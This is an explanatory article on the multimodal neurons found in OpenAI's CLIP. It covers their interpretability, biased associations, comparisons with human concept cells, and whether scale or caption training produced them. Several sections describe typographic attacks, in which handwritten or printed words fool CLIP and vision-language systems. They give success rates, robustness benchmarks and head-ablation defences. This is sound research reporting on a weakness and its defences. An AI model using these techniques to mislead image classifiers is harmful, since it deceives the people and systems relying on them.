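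Medium activations are much more common than strong ones, so a label based on the top images, such as "African flags and maps", would be wrong for most of the pictures that activate the neuron. Similarly, the "mental illness" neuron responds most strongly to words such as "therapy", "depression" and "psycho", but at low to medium activations it responds to ordinary sadness.

A label is also limited by what the labeller knows. Goh and colleagues called one neuron the East Africa neuron, but they reported that the word that activated it most was "Ghana", a country in West Africa. They acknowledged lacking the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences between the three neurons. They had to look up the word "Imbewu", the title of a South African television drama, when it appeared in a feature visualization for a South African neuron.

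### Biased associations

Some neurons associate a group of people with a stereotype. OpenAI listed a Middle East neuron (1895) associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron (395) that responds to Latin America, and a neuron (1257) that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compared the last one to earlier systems' photo-tagging failures, which it considered unacceptable.

Goh and colleagues checked whether the association with terrorism was a quirk of one neuron. They ran pictures of written words through the model, recorded each word's activations as a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. All pictures of black text on white look much alike, and for that reason alone "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98. To correct for this, they subtracted the average vector for 10,000 English words. "Terrorist" then had a similarity of 0.52 with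 "Muslims", higher than with any other word that didn't contain "terror". The association therefore exists across the layer, and removing one neuron would probably not eliminate it.

A neuron that responds to a sensitive subject doesn't always make the model's output prejudiced. CLIP has a "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech and sexual content, and the team noted that such a neuron could help match a hateful image to a caption that refutes it. They treated these neurons as warning signs that call for tests of the model's behaviour.

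OpenAI's announcement and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave different views on how easily such associations could be removed, neither supported by an experiment. The announcement said the associations would probably persist even after further training for a particular use. Sutskever was interviewed the same day for Kahn's *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you* (2021). He thought a fairly small number of extra training examples, chosen to break an association, could correct it.

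### How many neurons a person can interpret

To get an estimate that didn't depend on picking good examples, Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable. Another 9 (18%) were polysemantic but had facets that a person could interpret, and they could not yet interpret the remaining 3 (6%).

They gave a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the interpretable share. It follows from the standard formula for a proportion $\hat p$ in a sample of size $n$:

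$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.76 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{50}} = 0.76 \pm 0.12$$

The square root is the standard error, about 0.060, and a normally distributed estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value 95% of the time. The formula is less accurate for small samples. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, is 63% to 86%, which still supports the conclusion that most of the neurons are interpretable. The estimates for the smaller groups are much less certain. The Wilson interval for the share of uninterpretable neurons is 2% to 16%.

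Both intervals account only for sampling error, not for errors of judgement. Members of the team looked at each neuron's feature visualizations, top images and top words and judged whether they made sense together. The team didn't report how often two judges agreed, or ask anyone to use the labels to predict the neurons' responses to new pictures. Prediction is a stricter test, and only a handful of neurons, such as the Trump neuron, had anything close to it.

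Deciding whether a neuron responds to a single subject also takes more interpretation when the subject is abstract than when it is something concrete, like wheels or dog snouts. The Hitler neuron responds to German food, for example, so whether it counts as polysemantic depends on whether German food is considered part of its subject. A lenient judge would therefore favour CLIP over an older classifier.

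The count also has no baseline. Goh and colleagues did not have the same judges rate 50 neurons from InceptionV1, so we can't conclude from the 76% that CLIP is easier to interpret than older classifiers. Their only comparison was an informal impression that single neurons were more interpretable than random directions in the layer. In the interview with Kahn, Goh described the findings as "maybe evidence" that neural networks are less incomprehensible than people had thought.

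In a later automated study, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found far more mixing of concepts within single neurons. They measured how each neuron affects CLIP's output through later attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. They expressed each effect as a direction in the space that images and captions share, then described the direction with a short list of texts. Each neuron corresponded to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. They used these mixtures to mass-produce pictures that CLIP misclassified, so the unrelated concepts were not just artefacts of the descriptions.

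These results don't refute the 76%, because Gandelsman and colleagues studied neurons in CLIP's transformer models rather than the final layer of a ResNet, and described what a neuron does to the output rather than which pictures activate it most. But *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) found mixed neurons in the ResNet models as well. It split each neuron's contribution by the attention head it passes through. The resulting neuron-head pairs were often less polysemantic than whole neurons, though still partly polysemantic. One pair, for example, responded to butterfly patterns on clothing, a narrower subject than its neuron's.

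### Conjoined neurons

Polysemantic neurons in CLIP respond to subjects that are unrelated in meaning but often superficially similar, an odd pattern that Goh and colleagues had not seen before. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another responds to actors and velociraptors, and a third to Christmas and the word "ass". The team called these neurons "conjoined".

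InceptionV1 has a well-known polysemantic neuron that responds to cat heads and cars. It appears to respond to two separate things rather than to a shared feature, such as a resemblance between headlights and eyes, because feature visualization produces a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as the chrome and corners of a car. A conjoined neuron falls between these two cases. For example, one responds to the written words "Philip" and "Philippines", which share letters, and also to the different subjects associated with each word.

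Spelling also affects the vectors for written words. The nearest neighbours of "France" include related words such as "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs", which are spelled similarly. Those of "Xbox" include both "Nintendo" and "Lightbox". Because CLIP learns to read from pixels, it can confuse words that look alike, which gives it a source of polysemantic neurons that a classifier that can't read wouldn't have.

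Goh and colleagues suggested that the neuron might have formed early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart, and never separated them. They also suggested that the words might still be hard to distinguish in some pictures, such as those with very large lettering, or that joining them might help the model pack more concepts into the layer, which would fit the superposition hypothesis. They could not rule out coincidence either. The more facets a neuron has, the more likely it is that two of its subjects will resemble each other by chance, and nobody had estimated how many such resemblances to expect.

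### The comparison with human neurons

Cammarata compared CLIP's neurons to a famous result in neuroscience, and that comparison framed the whole article. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded the activity of neurons in eight epilepsy patients. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, to find where their seizures began. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures. The researchers then showed three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response.

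The researchers recorded 993 units, meaning signals from one neuron or a small cluster. 132 units responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. Only eight units responded selectively to a person or object and also to its name. Another unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient thought both buildings were the Opera House.

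Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells and have since found many more. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 1,415 units in 17 patients. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and 86 of those also responded to the corresponding written name.

Some human neurons clearly resemble CLIP's Spider-Man neuron. OpenAI also noted that other researchers had found human neurons for emotions and animals, as in CLIP. But a neuron that responded to "exactly one picture" was tested on only a short list of pictures. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) estimated in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* that each neuron responds to about 0.54% of the things a person can recognize. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron would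 respond to about 50 to 150 of them.

A neuron like that could easily seem to have a single subject. If a neuron responds to 100 things out of 20,000, or 0.5%, and the patient sees 88 unrelated pictures, the chance that it responds to none of them is $0.995^{88}$, or about 64%. The chance that it responds to exactly one is about 28%, and to two or more about 7%. So if the neuron responds at all, there is about an 80% chance that it responds to only one picture. Quian Quiroga and colleagues made the same point informally. They would probably not have found the Jennifer Aniston neuron with so few pictures if each neuron had only one subject, and some units did respond to two people. The evidence from CLIP is better in this respect because researchers can test one of its neurons on millions of pictures.

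Human neurons and CLIP neurons also differ in the kind of associations they make. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) report in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. They interpret this as a sign that such neurons link things through personal experience rather than general categories. The team studying CLIP found no Aniston neuron, but it did find a *Friends* neuron that responds to her. CLIP learns its associations from millions of captions written by many different people, so it is not surprising that its neurons resemble general topics more than one person's memories.

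Neuroscientists also disagree about what the human neurons encode. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* analysed recordings from 15 patients and concluded that neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to pictures from one region of a space of visual features. On this account, a neuron might respond to two faces because they look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject a similar account of face neurons, partly because that study showed each picture only once and set a low threshold for a response. Visual similarity also can't easily explain a response to a written name.

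Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, tested the comparison with brain scans. For each pair of pictures in a set of 50, they measured how much a network's responses differed and how much activity patterns in the hippocampus differed, then checked whether the two sets of differences matched. Networks trained on more than one kind of input, such as images with text, matched the hippocampus better as a group than networks trained on only images or only text. The difference between CLIP and an ordinary ResNet was not significant on its own. The study had only five participants, and brain scans average over too many cells to reveal a concept cell, so the result is weak evidence that the networks and the hippocampus are broadly similar and no evidence that their individual neurons match.

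Goh and colleagues thought the neuroscience term "concept neuron" might lead people to read too much into CLIP's neurons. They also avoided "grandmother neuron", the name for a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother, because CLIP's neurons respond to many associated things. For example, a Barack Obama neuron responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron responds to pictures of breakfast.

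They preferred to think of these neurons as a visual version of topic features, which language models use to represent what a text is about. The choice affects what counts as a correct prediction. If the morning neuron detects the concept of morning, its response to a plate of eggs at midday is an error, but if it measures how closely a picture relates to the topic of mornings, a weak response to the eggs is expected.

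## Typographic attacks as a test of what the neurons mean

If a neuron responds both to an object and to the object's written name, putting the wrong name on something should fool the model. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack and tried it with handwritten labels and then with software. The attacks are a useful check on the meanings the team had assigned to CLIP's neurons, because they require a prediction about new pictures, and most of those meanings had never been tested that way.

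### How a poodle becomes a piggy bank

The best-known example involves neuron 1330, which OpenAI labelled the finance neuron. It responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". OpenAI trained a linear probe to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories, and limited it to a few neurons per category so that a person could read its weights. For "piggy bank", as Gizmodo reported, the probe combines the finance neuron with one for "dolls, toys".

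That is a sensible way to recognize real piggy banks. But a linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, so it can't require money and toys to appear together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "piggy bank" score is 2 × finance + 1 × toys, and the "poodle" score is 3 × dog.

| Picture | Finance | Toys | Dog | "Piggy bank" score | "Poodle" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
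| Piggy bank | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Poodle covered in dollar signs | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The dollar signs leave the poodle score at 3, but a single neuron raises the piggy bank score above it, without any contribution from the toy neuron. In this example, the defaced poodle even gets a higher piggy bank score than the real piggy bank does.

According to Vice's *Ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper*, the model also classified a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and vaulted ceilings as piggy banks when the researchers put dollar signs on them. These look nothing like each other or like a piggy bank, so the dollar signs must be the main cause of the misclassification.

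OpenAI described the attack as forcing the finance neuron to fire, but the researchers only changed the picture, and a row of dollar signs will affect other neurons too. The piggy-bank explanation is plausible at every step, though these other neurons may cause part of the effect. A cleaner test would hold the finance neuron at zero and check whether CLIP classified the altered picture as a poodle again. Goh and colleagues did manipulate neurons directly in a test involving emotions. They artificially raised a neuron's activation while the model processed a blank image, and the score for the matching emotion word went up.

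### The success rates

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. Radford proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss tested them. To measure how often they work, the team used software to write a word over 1,000 ImageNet validation images, in the same eight positions and lettering style each time. An attack succeeded if it moved the image into the target category, not counting images that the model had already put there.

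The model was RN50x4, which classified 74.2% of the images correctly before the software added any text.

| Target category | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

With 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is at most about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the differences between the rows. The famous piggy-bank attack is the weakest of the four and fails on most images. Goh and colleagues report that their best attacks succeed 97% of the time while changing about 7% of the pixels. The rates in the table are for linear probes, but Voss confirmed that the attacks work on the zero-shot classifier too.

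The model can give a wrong answer a very high score. For a photograph of a chihuahua, its top answer was "Chihuahua" at 17.5%, just ahead of "Miniature Pinscher". When the team wrote "pizza" on the photograph eight times, "pizza" scored 83.7% and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%.

Goh and colleagues compared these results with adversarial patches, which are stickers that make a network misclassify the objects they are stuck to, for example as toasters. The success rates were similar, though the attacks were tested on different models. Designing a patch requires an optimization program, but an attacker can write a typographic attack by hand, without access to the model's workings. However, typographic attacks only work on models that respond to written words.

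### Labelled apples and coloured words

In the demonstration that newspapers reported, the researchers taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo noted that the model was more confident in this answer than in its answer for the plain apple.

Whether this is an error is debatable. CLIP learned from web captions, and a caption for a photograph of an apple labelled "iPod" would very likely mention the iPod. By that standard "iPod" is a reasonable answer, and it is wrong only because the user wanted to know what kind of object was in the picture. This argument doesn't apply to the linear probe, which was trained on object labels. But few ImageNet photographs have a misleading word written across them, so training did little to discourage the probe from relying on neurons that respond to text.

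Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, soon produced many more examples and described the model's behavior as "read first, look later". When they wrote "beetle" on an apple without including "beetle" among the available labels, CLIP chose the nearest one, "bee". This fits the idea that the attack works through a word's meaning as well as its spelling.

Other examples suggest limits. The word "bike" in small letters on a photograph of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence in the car label but didn't change the label, while "mountain bike" and "oxcart" in larger letters did. On a crossword puzzle already full of other words, "meat loaf" became the top label only if it was big enough to stand out. Misspelling a label broke the attack only some of the time. When Noever and Noever spelled "alphabet" in letters made of spider webs, CLIP labeled the image "spider web", so the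 picture can also override the word. These are single images built by hand, with no success rates, so they don't show how often each result occurs.

Goh and colleagues compared the attacks to the Stroop effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1930s. People are slower and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" in red ink. CLIP had a very high error rate when the team used zero-shot classification to test it on the ink colour in the same kind of image.

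CLIP's colour neurons are a likely explanation. The yellow neuron also responds to the written word "yellow", so that word in blue ink should activate both it and any neuron for blue. A classifier that receives only those two activations can't tell which came from the ink. The resemblance to people is loose, because people usually get the ink colour right by taking longer over a harder case, whereas CLIP does the same amount of computation for every image.

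### How much the attacks confirm

Chris Olah told 80,000 Hours that some people might be overestimating the attacks as a safety concern, and that he wouldn't be surprised if there were a fairly easy solution. Olah valued the attacks as a way to test an interpretation. People who interpret neural networks can easily fool themselves about what they have found, and turning a finding into a concrete prediction about the model's behaviour is a good way to catch such mistakes.

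The attacks are only partly a prediction of that kind. Radford proposed them because CLIP had been found to use text to classify images, and that finding suggests written words could mislead it, even to someone who has not looked at single neurons. The choice of words is better evidence. The team found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by searching for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text, and none of the three is the name of its target category. Adding "meow" made CLIP classify nearly half of all images as Siamese cats, which would not be expected if it merely compared written words with category names. The team found "shark", "pizza", "iPod", "rifle", "radio" and "library" by trying out short category names, so those words do not provide the same evidence.

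Still, many people would guess "trash" for a waste container without studying the neurons. To measure how much the neurons helped, Goh and colleagues would have needed to compare their words with guesses from people who hadn't studied the neurons, and to count the neuron-inspired words that failed. They report neither the comparison nor the count. The attacks support the claims that these neurons respond to both words and objects and that the classifier uses those responses, but they are weaker evidence that studying neurons can reveal flaws nobody would otherwise have thought of.

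A successful attack also does not confirm a neuron's whole label. The most successful of the four measured attacks, "trash", relied on a waste-container neuron that also responds to necklaces. The researchers understood the neuron's response to waste containers well enough to exploit it, and the attack would have worked just as well if they had never noticed its response to necklaces.

The labels also omit how strongly a neuron responds to each kind of picture and what the classifier does with that response. A person who knows that a neuron is about finance might guess that it responds to dollar signs, but would not know that a few of them can outweigh a whole dog in the classifier's decision. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found a related problem with labels based on a neuron's strongest activations, which account for only a very small percentage of its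 causal effect. They propose describing each neuron as a weighted combination of concepts instead.

The attacks also give a reason to doubt that abstraction is a sign of better concepts. OpenAI discussed them under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction" and called the neurons' ability to generalize from the literal to the iconic a possible "double-edged sword". A person's concept of an apple covers photographs, drawings and the written word, but the person also knows that the word isn't a fruit. CLIP's multimodal neurons respond to the same range of images without making that distinction. A neuron can therefore be abstract and fairly interpretable while still merging an object with its written name, which no person would do.

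### Written words and visible objects inside the network

A single neuron can fail to distinguish written words from the visual concepts they describe even when the network as a whole distinguishes them. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) found a deep-rooted correlation between the two in CLIP's image encoder. But a linear projection of CLIP's vectors can separate them, according to the summary of that paper in *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025).

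The simplest linear projection removes a single direction $w$ of length one from a vector $v$:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot w)\,w$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an iPod in a picture produces the vector (1, 1, 0) and the written word "iPod" produces (1, 0, 1). The first entry is shared, like a multimodal neuron. Projecting out the written word's direction reduces the word's vector to (0, 0, 0) and changes the pictured iPod's vector to (0.5, 1, −0.5), which has about 87% of its original length. Because the two vectors overlap, the projection removes some of what the network encoded about the object, but it keeps most of it. If the two vectors had been identical, no projection could have removed one and kept the other. Real images contain many different words, so a useful projection has to remove many directions at once.

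*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) examines where written words enter the image vector in five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, a collection of openly released CLIP-type models. A vision transformer keeps one vector for each patch of the picture and an extra one, the class token, that belongs to no patch. Attention heads copy information from the patches into the class token, which ends up as the summary of the whole picture.

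The researchers wrote a wrong label at a random place on each image in a 100-category subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to recover the true category and one to recover the written label. Accuracy for the true category rose gradually. Accuracy for the written label stayed low through the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, ending above 99% in all five models. The networks seem to build up information about objects gradually and to add information about the written word in a few late steps.

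To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally had very little. They scored each head by the share of its attention to the picture that landed on the text:

$$T = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

Here $A_t(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch $t$ of photograph $x$ in that head. In ViT-B, the smallest model, most heads had no particular preference, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The highest-scoring head also attended strongly to some ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which the researchers found watermarks and copyright notices.

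A head that attends to text may still have no influence on the answer, so the researchers intervened on the heads directly, a kind of test that was never run on the finance neuron. Each head divides its attention between the patches and the class token. Shifting attention away from the patches made the attacks less effective, and shifting it towards the patches made them more effective.

Their defence tests heads one at a time, starting with the highest score, and blocks a head from writing to the class token if that improves accuracy on attacked images. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images has dropped by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help. It blocks at most 10.1% of a model's heads and requires no retraining.

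The table gives each model's accuracy on the 100 ImageNet categories, ordered by model size. The figures for the undefended models are derived from the changes that Hufe and colleagues report.

| Model | Ordinary images | Attacked images | Attacked images, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% |
| ViT-g | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
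| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% |

The defence recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also helped on three sets of photographs with real written labels, and it usually changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than a percentage point. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the added text covers part of the picture, not because the model reads it. On a CLIP model for classifying skin lesions, written labels lowered accuracy by as much as 22 percentage points, and the defence recovered up to 19 of them.

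An earlier defence, Defense-Prefix, learns an extra piece of text to put in front of each category name. On ViT-L it reached 82.8% on the photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues had collected, compared with 60.6% for the newer method, but it did worse on the other two sets. A "dyslexic" model is also a bad choice for searching for pictures by the text in them. And the newer method protects only the class token, so a system that also uses the patch vectors can still pick up the written words.

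These results partly support Olah's guess that a fairly easy solution might exist. They also suggest that seeing and reading are easier to separate in the network's internal connections than in its final neurons. But the evidence comes from transformers, while RN50x4, the model with the finance neuron, is a convolutional network. Its only attention layer is at the very end, so it has no comparable set of attention heads for reading text that could be switched off.

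### Vulnerability and model size

The losses in the table above show no steady trend with model size. From smallest to largest, the five models lose 27, 28, 30, 37 and 23 percentage points when the words are added, so the largest model loses the least and the second largest loses the most.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested many more models. Nine people used their phones to photograph everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside a note reading "taxi". This produced 1,162 photographs with 660 different objects and 206 words. The researchers made a second version of each photograph by painting over the handwriting in the colour of the note. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the word, because the note covers the same part of the scene in both.

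The researchers gave 99 CLIP-style models two options for each photograph, the object and the written word. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score well below 50% means the written word is swaying the model's answers.

| Image encoder | Training data | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool (extra large) | 99.5% | 74.7% |
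| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| ViT-g/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 61.9% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% |

Across all 99 models, handwriting lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. When the researchers replaced the handwriting with the same words in a computer font, the loss was 36 points, perhaps because print is easier to read. Tests with printed text, like the ones from 2021, may somewhat overstate the effect of handwritten notes.

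Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a model's parameter count and its vulnerability to typographic attacks. OpenAI's original CLIP models did much worse than the others at every size. The 36.6% for RN50, the smallest of OpenAI's ResNets, is close to the ResNets' average of 35.8%, so the larger ones can't have done much better as a group. So the models in which Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons are among the easiest to fool, and making them bigger doesn't seem to help or hurt much.

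Training data make a much clearer difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten versions of the network ViT-B/16 trained on different datasets. Accuracy on the handwritten notes ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. Two of the datasets were the large and extra-large versions of DataComp. The model trained on the extra-large version was easier to fool, with 68.4% accuracy compared with 80.1% for the other. This might mean that more data make a model better at reading text and so easier to fool, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

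Another pair of networks suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount. The network trained on a version of the CommonPool collection scored 88.7%. The score fell to 71.2% for the network trained on a filtered version, in which the collection's creators had kept only the images that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rated a good match for their captions. Westerhoff and colleagues think that the filter passed on ViT-L/14's weakness. A model that reads text in images probably gives higher ratings to images that show the words of their captions, so the filtered collection contains more of them and a network trained on it learns to rely on text too.

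Patch size and image size also matter. Among models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B's score fell from 74.7% to 69.2% when its patches shrank from 32 pixels to 16. The score of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 40.1% to 33.9% in the version that takes larger images. Smaller patches and larger images give a network a more detailed view, which probably makes handwriting easier to read. The biggest transformers use 14-pixel patches, so this effect can make model size look harmful when it isn't. Among the models with 14-pixel patches and LAION-2B data, the scores from smallest to largest are 62.5%, 63.0%, 61.9% and 70.9%, nearly flat until the largest model.

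### Models that answer in words

Westerhoff and colleagues gave the same photographs to chatbot-style systems from 2024 and 2025, which pass the output of an image encoder to a large language model. They asked each system which of the two things the picture showed.

| System | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
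| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Size does seem to help here, though not steadily. In both the LLaVA and Gemma families, the middle model is no better than the smallest, and only the largest is much more robust. Llama 3.2 Vision has far more parameters than the largest LLaVA but does worse, so the language model's size can't be the only factor.

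The LLaVA systems are the most informative about CLIP because all three use the same image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with the larger input. That encoder gets 33.9% on the handwritten notes when used alone as a zero-shot classifier. The largest LLaVA gets 84.9%, so the encoder must still pass on enough information to tell the object from the note. CLIP fails to use that information when it chooses an answer by comparing one summary vector with each label. However, LLaVA has two advantages besides its language model. It receives the patch vectors, which preserve where the word was in the picture, and it is asked explicitly what the picture depicts.

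## Whether size or training on captions produced the abstract neurons

CLIP differs from earlier image classifiers in many ways besides size. RN50x4, the model that Goh and colleagues studied most closely, has about 12 times as many image-side parameters as InceptionV1, the older classifier they compared it with. RN50x4 was also trained on about 300 times as many pictures, with captions instead of category labels.

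| | InceptionV1 | CLIP RN50x4 |
|---|---|---|
| Image-side parameters | About 7 million | About 87 million |
| Training pictures | About 1.28 million | About 400 million |
| Text supplied with each picture | One of 1,000 category labels | A caption from the web |
| Training objective | Choose the right category | Match each picture to its caption |
| Design | Inception (2014) | Enlarged ResNet-50 with attention pooling |
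| Input width | 224 pixels | 288 pixels |

Any of these differences might explain why RN50x4 has a Spider-Man neuron while the InceptionV1 neuron responds only to photographed faces. The labels alone might explain it, because ImageNet has no category for Spider-Man, so a classifier of any size could get a perfect score without connecting a man in a costume to the written word "spider". A fair test of size has to compare models that match in at least some rows of the table.

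### What the CLIP models show about size

The CLIP models differ in size but are alike in most other ways, and Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every one they examined. The image encoder of the smallest, RN50, has 38.3 million parameters, fewer than AlexNet's 60 million. So CLIP probably didn't need an unusually large number of parameters to develop abstract neurons. The comparison with AlexNet is loose, since most of AlexNet's parameters are in its last few layers, and Goh and colleagues didn't report searching AlexNet for neurons that respond to written words.

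Abstract neurons could still be more common or clearer in the larger CLIP models. The study reports only one count for several models, the share of neurons whose five strongest words are all geographic. That share was 2.5% in RN50x4 and between 2% and 4% in the others, but Goh and colleagues didn't give the figure for each of the others, so the share could rise, fall or stay flat as models get larger.

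"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" estimates that 76% of neurons are interpretable, but it doesn't break this figure down by model size either. The sample of 50 neurons was too small for that comparison. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% between two models, at the 5% significance level, would have required about 290 neurons from each. The researchers' difficulty with feature visualization on the largest models would also have made a fair comparison harder.

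### How captions could make a vision network abstract

Goh and colleagues attributed the abstract neurons to CLIP's connection to language rather than its size. Language models usually develop topic features. When an image encoder and a text encoder are trained to produce matching outputs, either the text encoder loses those features or the image encoder develops visual versions of them. Many researchers hope to "ground" language models by connecting them to images or other tasks. Goh and colleagues called the effect in CLIP "inverse grounding" because the vision network becomes more abstract through its connection to language.

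The way CLIP compares a picture with a caption makes this plausible. If we ignore where things are in the picture, the score is roughly

$$\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the final-layer neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text vector and $W$ is a matrix that stays fixed after training. Only multiplication and addition happen after the picture and caption meet, so the image encoder must already have worked out anything in the picture that the caption mentions. A photograph of someone in costume, a comic panel and a film title will all tend to have captions about Spider-Man. To score well, all three need activations that $W$ matches to the same text vectors.

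This explains why CLIP would represent Spider-Man as one subject, but not why a single neuron would represent him. The formula also works if the subject is spread across a hundred neurons. Goh and colleagues described the approximation as somewhat extreme, although its predictions held when they tested it on emotion words.

The researchers' one piece of evidence about the training objective was an earlier version of CLIP that had learned to generate captions word by word instead of matching them to images. Its features seemed similar, which suggests that the contrastive loss isn't essential, but the similarity was only an impression. Both versions learned from captions, so the comparison can't show whether captions were necessary.

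Olah told 80,000 Hours that CLIP's early layers look much like those of other vision models and that the unusual neurons appear towards the end. This fits the caption explanation, because the end of the encoder is where its output has to match the text. But ordinary classifiers also have their most complex features in the late layers, so an effect of size might appear there too.

### How people read the finding in 2021

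Olah cited Hilton's experiment, not CLIP, as evidence for the scaling prediction. He used CLIP mainly to support universality, the idea that networks with different designs and training data develop many of the same features. He told 80,000 Hours that the early layers were further evidence for universality, and that researchers had previously seen multimodal neurons only in humans.

Other readers were more interested in what the neurons implied about intelligence. The Decoder, a news site about AI, explained the study using the idea of a "grandmother cell" from neuroscience. Someone who shared the study on a forum for AI safety researchers wrote that the result shouldn't be very surprising after GPT-3 and DALL-E, two earlier OpenAI models, but still felt uncomfortably close to a network that understands abstract concepts.

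In another online discussion, one person predicted that AI systems that handle several kinds of input would be much harder to interpret than pure language models. Another doubted this and cited the CLIP neurons, suggesting that such input might encourage a network to represent human concepts more explicitly. This argument concerns what a network learns from, so it would apply equally to a small network.

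### The same network with and without captions

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues compared vision transformers trained as ordinary classifiers with CLIP transformers of the same design. The networks were ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which have about 87 million image-side parameters. They interpreted the neurons using feature visualization and example images from ImageNet.

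In CLIP's version, a neuron in the tenth of twelve layers responded to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, and another responded to disco balls, loudspeakers, a record player and a performer. Ghiasi and colleagues labelled them "morbidity" and "music". A neuron in the fifth layer responded to pictures made of two images side by side, which might be captioned "before and after". Others seemed to respond to views from above and to many copies of the same object. The researchers didn't find such features in the ordinary classifiers, whose neurons responded to single objects or common backgrounds.

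Size can't explain these differences, because the networks were nearly the same size. But the CLIP versions had also learned from far more pictures. The researchers judged the features by eye and showed selected examples, without counting the abstract neurons in each network, so they might have missed a few in the classifiers.

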